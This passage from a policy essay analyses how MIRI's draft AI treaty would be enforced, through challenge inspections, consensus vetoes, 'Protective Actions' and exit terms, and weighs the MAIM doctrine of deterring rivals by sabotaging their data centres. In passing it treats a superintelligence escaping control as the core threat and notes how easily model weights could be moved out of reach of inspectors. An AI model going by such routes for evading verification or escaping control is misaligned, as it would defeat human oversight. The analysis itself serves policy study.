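| **Inspectors enter the site** | 24 hours after the order | The suspect and the accuser approve the inspectors |
| **The council finds a violation and chooses a penalty** | None | Every council member |
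| **A member takes "Protective Actions"** | None | Only the member that acts |

While the suspected country prepared to open the site, officials from other members could watch it and search the people and vehicles leaving. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council changed the limit. That limit is almost three times the number the United States wanted in its 1963 test-ban talks with the Soviet Union.

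A day's warning would be too short to hide the hardware. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, and satellites would probably detect the lorries needed to move them. Software is easier to remove. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive or can be sent over a fast internet connection in about 15 minutes. Inspectors would therefore probably learn whether the warehouse held too many chips, but might not learn what the chips had been used for.

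If the United States waited the full five days for an explanation and the council then acted at once, inspectors could enter on the sixth day. By then, 10,000 H100s could have done about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is five times the cap on training but only a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-4. A government can apparently also request an inspection without waiting for an explanation, which would save most of that time. The council is the greater risk of delay because it has no deadline for a decision.

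### What the council can do to a violator

If the council finds a violation, it can:

- require extra monitoring or tighter restrictions on the country's AI work;
- require the country to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend that members take Protective Actions.

The council can give orders only to the violator. When it calls for sanctions, each member decides whether to impose them, so the free-rider problem that Slantchev describes would remain. Surrendering hardware is the best-designed of the four penalties because it removes the means of violating the agreement again, but it requires the violator to cooperate.

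Protective Actions are the draft's answer to a violator that won't cooperate. They include cyberattacks to sabotage a project, seizure of its chips, and military strikes to disable or destroy them. Any member may take them against any state or group, inside the agreement or outside it, if it has credible evidence that the target is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules or is about to. It doesn't need the council's approval, but it has to follow several rules:

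- It should try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, except in emergencies or when time is short.
- It must limit harm to civilians where practical, "subject to mission requirements".
- It may not use the action to take territory or resources, overthrow a government or pursue wider military aims.
- It must publish a statement that explains the purpose, identifies the targets and gives the conditions for stopping.
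- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, the owner surrenders or destroys the chips, or it decides for itself that the threat has passed.

The other members promise not to retaliate or impose sanctions in response. The council reviews each action afterwards, and if it finds that a member acted unnecessarily or excessively, it can impose the same penalties as for any other violation.

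Two of these conditions are looser than they look. The draft presumes that any unauthorized training above the cap aims at superintelligence, so even a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, would count as an attempt to build it. Bombing a data centre over such a run should still fail the requirement that the action be necessary and proportionate. The rule about trying sanctions first is easy to escape because ten thousand H100s can cross the cap in little more than a day, so a government could describe almost any suspected run as an emergency.

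### When the suspect is a small state

The procedure works best if the warehouse is in a small country with no powerful allies. The United States and China would both want to stop the project, and neither would lose anything by voting for an inspection. Within about a week they could have inspectors inside and an order to hand over the chips. The small state would have no vote and could join the council's discussion only by invitation. If it refused to comply, the two governments could cut off its supply of chips without waiting for anyone else.

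A small state protected by one of the two founders could escape all of this. Syria's experience with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, shows the value of a wider vote. FDD (2025), a hawkish American think tank, reports that the members suspended Syria's voting rights and its right to hold office in April 2021 after prolonged non-compliance. Russia, Syria's ally, opposed the suspension but could not veto it, as it could have done with a seat on a council that acted by consensus. Even so, the penalty was mild and came more than seven years after Syria joined the convention.

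### When the suspect is the United States or China

If the warehouse were in China, the Chinese government could offer a plausible explanation and then veto an inspection, because the council acts only by consensus. China could also block a finding that it had broken the rules, an order to surrender chips, or a call for sanctions. The United States could do the same if China accused it. A deadlock would therefore protect the accused country, whereas under the Iran deal's snapback a deadlock restored sanctions.

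The veto matters less at declared data centres, where inspectors are already present and owners must switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check. It would do the most harm at hidden sites, where Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first.

The other side would also learn little from a veto, because an honest government might use it to protect military secrets. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the warehouse holds a forbidden project. If a cheat would always refuse an inspection and an honest government would refuse half the time, a refusal raises the chance only to 33 percent. If refusing were itself a serious breach, and an honest government therefore refused only a tenth of the time, the chance would rise to 71 percent. A duty to admit inspectors would therefore be useful even if they could not force their way in.

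After a veto, the United States would have to act on its own judgment. It would have some information to act on, because the technical body must pass everything it learns to both founders, and each runs its own intelligence effort. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires. They hope the draft's short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting. In a dispute between the two founders, however, the council could not rule against either.

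The history of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles suggests how such a dispute might go. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and years of talks failed to resolve the dispute. The United States left the treaty in 2019, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits either. Neither government attacked the other's missile factories. Most governments would probably also consider leaving an AI agreement less dangerous than bombing a nuclear power, even one they were convinced was cheating.

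If the United States did attack, the council would have to review the action, but the United States could veto any criticism. Any founder that attacked could do the same, and a founder that cheated could also use its veto to block inspections.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's default

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the accused much less control. Under its article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can request an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The OPCW's council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both have seats, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members don't vote to stop it.

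*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the 2025 draft's predecessor from If Anyone Builds It, fell between these two systems. Its council had 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and could approve an inspection by simple majority.

| | 2025 draft | Book's version | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | Consensus of the council | Majority of a 15-member council | Automatic unless three-quarters of the council objects |
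| **Does the accused vote?** | Yes, if on the council | Yes, if on the council | No |
| **Access** | 24 hours after the council's order | 24 hours after the agency's call | At most 108 hours after inspectors reach the country |
| **Inspectors** | Approved by accuser and accused | Agency staff, approved by both | OPCW staff, with no citizens of either country |
| **Protection against abuse** | 20 inspections a year in each country | 20 inspections a year in each country | The council can consider charging the accuser |

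Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council because it is faster and reflects where the power lies. The two leading governments might well refuse to let 13 others send inspectors to their military sites. But the draft's annual limit already protects them from harassment. The negotiators could keep that limit and drop the vote, letting each founder inspect a fixed number of suspected sites in the other's territory each year without asking permission. Excluding the accuser and the accused from the vote, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, would have the same effect on a council of two, because nobody would be left to object.

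The convention's rules for access to a site would suit AI less well. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the inspected country must give as much access as it can but may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. An inspector looking for nerve agents can still take samples from a covered machine, but one checking a training run needs to know what the computers have been doing. Inspectors also may not search people leaving a site, although any of them might be carrying a model. A rule that lets inspectors choose buildings at random would transfer better, since they could choose racks of chips the same way.

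No member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, the OPCW's Director-General reported in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). When governments suspected violations, they chose other kinds of mission, in Syria, the United Kingdom, Ukraine and elsewhere. Preparations are also incomplete. By May 2025, 51 members had not said where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use.

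The dispute over Russia's alleged chemical weapons followed the same pattern. FDD (2026) reported in February that other members had issued statements, kept Russia from helping to chair the council and asked Russia for clarification, but had not started a formal investigation. On 5 March France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom formally requested an explanation, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Russia replied on 13 March, within the ten-day limit. A member whose doubts remain unresolved 60 days after a request may ask for a special meeting of all the parties. France wrote to the council again on 4 May, the 60th day.

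The right to demand an inspection may have deterred some violations without being used, but the record cannot show this. Governments may avoid requesting inspections because a request is an open accusation, because it would reveal some of their intelligence, or because a search that found nothing would help a guilty country. Routine inspections avoid much of this. Scher and colleagues note that the 1991 American-Soviet treaty on strategic weapons led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. A fixed annual allowance could also make requests for surprise visits to suspected data centres routine rather than diplomatic events.

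### Is a strike on a data centre self-defence?

Scher and colleagues base Protective Actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". They argue that superintelligence would threaten every country and could arrive so quickly that states might have to defend themselves before an attack. A training run is not an armed attack, so their argument depends on how far the right extends to future threats.

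Many lawyers think a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen. They often cite a standard from the 1837 *Caroline* affair, in which British forces destroyed an American ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. Under that standard, the need for self-defence must be immediate, leaving no alternative and no time to deliberate. Far fewer lawyers accept force against a danger that might develop later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack.

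The case for an exception is stronger for superintelligence than it was for Osirak. A government can still deter a new nuclear power, but a superintelligence that had escaped control might be impossible to resist. If so, the last chance to act would come before any attack. But this reasoning applies only to a training run that might produce such a system, and nobody knows how much compute that would take. Under the treaty, every large unauthorized run is presumed to aim at superintelligence, but that presumption is not evidence that an attack is near.

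The members' agreement also could not settle whether a Protective Action is lawful. Members promise not to regard a proper one as aggression, but under Article 103 of the UN Charter, the Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty. A state outside the agreement has made no such promise, so the legal case for attacking it would rest entirely on the disputed reading of self-defence.

Members could argue that they had consented in advance to the use of force on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty offers some precedent, since it allows the organization to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But the Union's assembly must make that decision, whereas Scher and colleagues would let any single member decide, which is harder to defend as something the target accepted. The safest legal route would be authorization by the Security Council,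 which can permit force against a threat to peace. That might work against a small state without a protector, but the United States, China and Russia could each veto action against themselves or a friendly state.

### Mistakes and pretexts

A government acting alone on "credible evidence" could easily be wrong. If it treated the refusal in the warehouse example as proof, it would attack an innocent site two times out of three. Real governments would have more evidence than that, but they have still made such mistakes. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed the al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan. Officials said that a soil sample linked it to nerve gas, but they never produced convincing proof that the factory had made any. An AI data centre would be at least as hard to judge from outside, because a forbidden training run uses the same chips and electricity as permitted work.

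A strike can also make the facts harder to establish. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent for Protective Actions, but inspectors have since lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Under the draft, military action should stop once the coalition verifies that the threat is gone. A government that had just been bombed might expel the people who could verify that. Scher and colleagues say their precedents show only that governments can take such measures, not that the measures will work.

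The ban on seizing territory or overthrowing governments guards against states using enforcement as a pretext, but similar wording has failed before. In the 1960 treaty that guaranteed Cyprus's independence, Britain, Greece and Turkey each kept a right to act with the sole aim of restoring the arrangements the treaty had set up. Turkey cited that right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government, and Turkish troops still hold the north of the island.

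Every member, not only the United States and China, would have the right to take Protective Actions. If India and Pakistan both joined, either could attack the other, claiming evidence of a secret data centre there. The council could then judge whether the attack was justified, since neither country would have a veto. The review could therefore restrain medium-sized powers if the founders agreed, but it would not restrain the founders.

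### The promise not to retaliate

The members' promise not to retaliate covers only actions that meet all the conditions, so an attacked country could say that the attack was unnecessary or excessive. An innocent government would believe this, and a guilty one, having already broken the agreement, would have an incentive to claim it. Neither would have much reason to feel bound by the promise, especially if it had lost a data centre worth billions of dollars and its public wanted a response. A country planning to attack a nuclear power would have to assume that the promise would not prevent retaliation.

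The promise not to punish a state that attacks a violator might have more effect on other governments. The violator's allies and trading partners would have made that promise in advance, which would leave the violator more isolated. They might still break it if they doubted the evidence, but they would face some consequences for doing so.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they could have left the threat of force unstated, as most arms control agreements do. They wrote it down because they think deterrence is central to the agreement and works better when everyone knows what will happen. Explicit rules also let them add limits to prevent abuse. According to MIRI, governments that understood the danger might use force with or without a treaty, and the agreement is meant to prevent war by giving them other options first.

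The argument is persuasive for a small state that might otherwise misjudge how seriously other states took the matter. Under the draft, it knows which activities would invite an attack and what it must do to end one. Joining adds little danger, since the draft permits Protective Actions against outsiders on the same terms. But writing down a threat does little to make it believable when carrying it out could start a nuclear war. If a founder broke the rules and nobody acted, smaller states would also see the threat fail.

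Silence about an attack can sometimes prevent escalation. When Israel destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria in 2007, it did not admit the attack for more than ten years. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and President Bashar al-Assad could avoid retaliating without seeming to accept a humiliation. A public statement naming the targets, as the draft requires, would have made that harder. But an unacknowledged attack would also escape the review meant to catch mistakes, so allowing silence would weaken the protection against abuse. The draft might do better to let the attacker report privately to the council first.

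### Changing the agreement and leaving it

The United States and China could change the agreement without the other members' consent. An amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees on it. Other members may suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the council need not adopt their proposals. Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects the limits against short-term pressure to relax them. That protection lasts only while at least one of the two countries wants to keep the limits. If both wanted to train larger models, they could immediately raise the cap for themselves and leave in place chip controls that mainly restrained everyone else.

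*If Anyone Builds It* proposed nearly the opposite rule. The main text of its treaty could change only if no member objected, so any one of perhaps 190 governments could have blocked an amendment. That would have protected smaller states but might have made the treaty impossible to update. A compromise might require approval from both founders and a majority of the other members, at least for changes that loosened the limits.

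As under the cap treaty, a member may leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must help inspectors ensure that it will be unable to build dangerous AI, and it must remove its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it remains subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues say they found no earlier treaty that goes this far, and they admit that later sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

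These terms would make leaving unattractive to a government that used AI mostly for ordinary services, since it would lose its chips and gain only the right to do research it could not carry out. They would not stop a government that left to race for superintelligence. Such a government could finish a very large training run within days, so it would have no reason to give a year's notice or let inspectors disable the machines it needed. It would expel the inspectors, and the agreement's remaining defence would be the threat of force.

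Scher and colleagues suggest that negotiators could add stronger barriers like those in Plan A and the Pause Button, which would let one government disable another's chips without a council vote. These barriers would improve on the draft's exit clause because a departing government would have given up part of its control before the dispute began.

For the United States, obeying the exit clause would mean surrendering or disabling roughly 30 million H100-equivalents, if its stock matches its share of the world's compute since 2022. A president who had just decided that the agreement threatened the country's supreme interests would be unlikely to do that. China would face the same choice with a smaller stock. Scher and colleagues also do not explain what would happen to the council. If the United States left before the founders had admitted anyone else, China would be the council's only member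 and could change the rules alone. American allies would then have a strong reason to leave as well.

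## Deterring a rival's AI project by threat of sabotage

If the United States or China broke the 2025 draft agreement, the council could not rule against it, and the other government would have to fall back on the threat of force. Some strategists would rely on that threat from the start, without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, at the time. They expect that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the others through AI, and that a state that foresaw this would hold back.

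The argument rests on four claims, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defended against critics:

- A rival can see the project, because frontier training needs huge data centres and most laboratories guard their secrets poorly.
- It can damage the project, because the data centres give off too much heat to bury easily and depend on a fragile supply chain.
- It would choose to, because it would be in danger whether the leader controlled a superintelligence or lost control of it.
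- The leader knows all this.

Deterrence by threat of sabotage doesn't require a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers already face this threat from each other, and say they are not urging anyone to attack. They describe a ladder of responses from spying and covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. A government that started near the bottom could show that it was serious and give the other side time to stop. To make the standoff safer, they propose that governments explain their ladders to each other, build data centres far from cities, and develop inspections that can tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI services.

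### A sanction without a rule

MAIM provides a sanction but no agreed limit, shared monitoring or body to judge disputes. Each government decides for itself what its rival may not do and whether the rival has done it.

Hendrycks and Khoja name one activity worth attacking over, which they call intelligence recursion, where a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. But AI takes over research gradually, and David Abecassis points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a state could move towards full automation in steps too small to justify a response. Wildeford and Delaney make the same objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and contrast sabotage threats with nuclear deterrence, where a launch is unmistakable.

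A rule about training runs would have the same problem if nobody had said where the line was. Suppose American officials think China would attack over a run somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP, with the line equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale. A run of 10²⁷ would have a 50 percent chance of crossing the line. If China let it pass, a run twice as large would have a 30 percent chance, and one 20 percent larger would have an 8 percent chance. If American companies made each run 20 percent larger than the last, they would reach 10²⁸ in 13 steps and cross China's line somewhere on the way. But the run that crossed it would be at most 20 percent larger than one China had tolerated, and Chinese officials would have to justify attacking a nuclear power over that difference.

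Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. American generals have said they might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how severe, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because AI companies routinely train larger models than before, while no country routinely disables foreign power grids. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments can clarify their limits through regular talks, and that if talks fail, mild sabotage will show a rival that it has gone too far. But the rival would then learn the limit by being punished for crossing it, and might not agree that it had crossed it.

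### Whether a rival would notice in time

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes two mistakes a government could make when monitoring a rival's AI project. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for dominance, and attack. Or it might count chips and data centres correctly but miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, even though they had been following Chinese AI for years.

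Speed makes both mistakes worse. MAIM, like a treaty, works only if detection and reaction together take less time than the breakout. Abecassis thinks a line drawn at automated research leaves almost no margin, since a project that crossed it might succeed before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the step from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. They add that inspections would let governments draw earlier lines with more room for error.

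According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect. The objection is strongest for research methods, which leave few outward signs. Satellites can already detect the largest data centres, so a government could at least begin by threatening those.

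Even an inspector inside the building might struggle to tell which work was dangerous. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspecting one exposes secrets about the other. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that would make military systems recognizable. These standards would help a government avoid attacking a commercial service by mistake, but would not help much against a company that was moving toward superintelligence with ordinary commercial models.

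### How much sabotage would deter

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would reliably stop a project, because its owners could rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these measures would take time and money away from research, and that a state which hardened its projects while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

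Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected that stopping voluntarily costs a state about as much as losing its project to sabotage, so it might as well try. Gan's payoffs show how much this matters. Let s be the chance that sabotage succeeds, and k what the state has spent on the project by then. If a sabotaged state otherwise ends up where it would have been had it complied, the threat deters it when

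C ≥ (1 − s)T + s(C − k),

which rearranges to

s ≥ (T − C) / (T − C + k).

In Gan's example T − C is 0.7, and racing costs 0.6 more than pausing. If sabotage came after the state had spent the whole 0.6, it would need a 54 percent chance of success to deter the state from racing. If it came when the state had spent only 0.1, it would need an 88 percent chance. Early sabotage is the safer way to stop a dangerous project, but it is a weaker deterrent because the state has less to lose.

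A government could make up the difference by threatening things other than the AI project, which would raise k. Abecassis warns that this replaces a threat to make the project fail with a threat to punish the country, which is more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project, because it would still slow a determined state and push it towards less risky methods.

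### Evidence from nuclear programmes

Governments have sabotaged or bombed several nuclear programmes, with very different results.

| Attack | Damage | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| **Iraq, 1981** | Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor | Iraq started a secret weapons programme |
| **Syria, 2007** | Israel destroyed a suspected reactor | Syria did not rebuild it |
| **Iran, about 2010** | The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked some centrifuges | Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium |
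| **Iran, June 2025** | Israel and the United States bombed the main sites | They attacked again eight months later |

Syria is the strongest example of sabotage working, but its nuclear programme appears to have depended on one building and on North Korean help. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also prompted it to start a weapons programme. Within ten years Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Even the attackers did not know how long the June 2025 strikes had delayed Iran's programme. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years.

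The Stuxnet worm probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to Abecassis. If a programme loses a share f of its machines and doesn't replace them, its remaining work takes 1 / (1 − f) times as long. A loss of 11 percent would therefore add about six weeks to a year's work, and an attacker would have to destroy half the machines to double the time.

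The United States has AI chips equivalent to roughly 32 million H100s, and the world's very large data centres hold the equivalent of about 12 million. Even if all of those chips were American and an attacker destroyed every one, a given amount of computing would take the United States about 1.6 times as long, and it would still have more than four times China's compute. If new chips kept arriving at the recent rate and there were data centres to house them, they would replace the loss in about five months. An attacker could delay that by also cutting off the supply from chip factories, but for China this would probably mean a war over Taiwan.

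Sabotage might work better against a single training run than against a country's whole stock of chips. The largest runs need tightly connected machines in one place, and saboteurs could also corrupt the model or leave its owners unsure whether they could trust it. But Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely and can return to a saved copy, so they might lose only the work done since that copy was made. In the war games that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and progress slowed on both sides but did not stop.

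A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that stealing a rival's model could count as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. The theft would also leave two states with a dangerous model.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

Under MAIM, a government has to strike first, based on a forecast of what its rival's project will become, whereas under nuclear deterrence it strikes back after an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and quotes the earlier RAND critique's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

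Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that most American and Chinese data centres will stay on home soil, which should protect them from all but the most aggressive attacks. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. According to Murphy's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, this was the first time a country had deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime. The strikes weaken the claim that such attacks are unthinkable, but they are little evidence of whether a government would attack a data centre in a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

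In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon judges that even very advanced AI would be unlikely to let a state destroy all of a careful rival's nuclear weapons or intercept those that survived. If so, a state that fell behind could still deter an invasion, and would have less reason to risk war by attacking its rival's data centres. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that governments act on what they believe. A leader who wrongly expected to lose the nuclear deterrent might still attack.

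Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race, and that MAIM's talks and inspections would reduce it. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* partly supports them. In its simplest model of the race between the United States and China, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the race less stable. So governments might attack each other's projects even without a doctrine that calls for it. A public doctrine could still increase the danger, because a government that had promised to act would find it harder to ignore a doubtful warning.

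Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each keeps up in AI and protects its data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend a more resilient AI industry. This advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. The better approach depends largely on how suddenly a lead in AI could become decisive. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and through many small steps, which would give a follower time to adapt. If a few months of automated research could make a lead decisive, the follower would have no good response to a leader with well-protected data centres.

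In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to strip it of power. If it does, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But by Delaney's own definitions, the first two steps already produce that delay, so its chance is 42 percent. The 42 percent includes a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States keeps going, which is the most dangerous outcome.

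### Using the threat to enforce a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will break AI treaties that are not backed by a threat of force. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and call the tools of MAIM "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements". A wary government would not agree to halt development unless it could detect and stop violations, and the fear of sabotage might push reluctant governments into talks. On this view, MAIM would keep the situation stable for some years while governments build a system of inspections.

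A treaty would fix much of what the critics object to. It would name the forbidden act in advance, let inspectors check for it, and give the accused government a chance to explain before anyone attacked. Abecassis wants the lines drawn earlier in any case, when states make advanced chips or gather large numbers of them in data centres, which outsiders can monitor. The Protective Actions in MIRI's later draft agreement combine such limits with a written threat of force.

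But a treaty and the threat of sabotage would also interfere with each other. Inspectors' reports would help a government plan the attacks that MAIM relies on, so the other side might refuse inspections for the reason Coe and Vaynman give. Each government would also want to keep looking for weaknesses in its rival's data centres, and would have to hide that work from the rival even though they were treaty partners. If one of them discovered an intrusion, it could not easily tell whether the other was preparing to enforce the treaty or to break it.

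Both governments could avoid some of this by agreeing openly on how each could disable the other's chips, as Kokotajlo proposes for Plan A. Neither would then need a secret way to sabotage declared sites, and using the agreed method would not require missiles.
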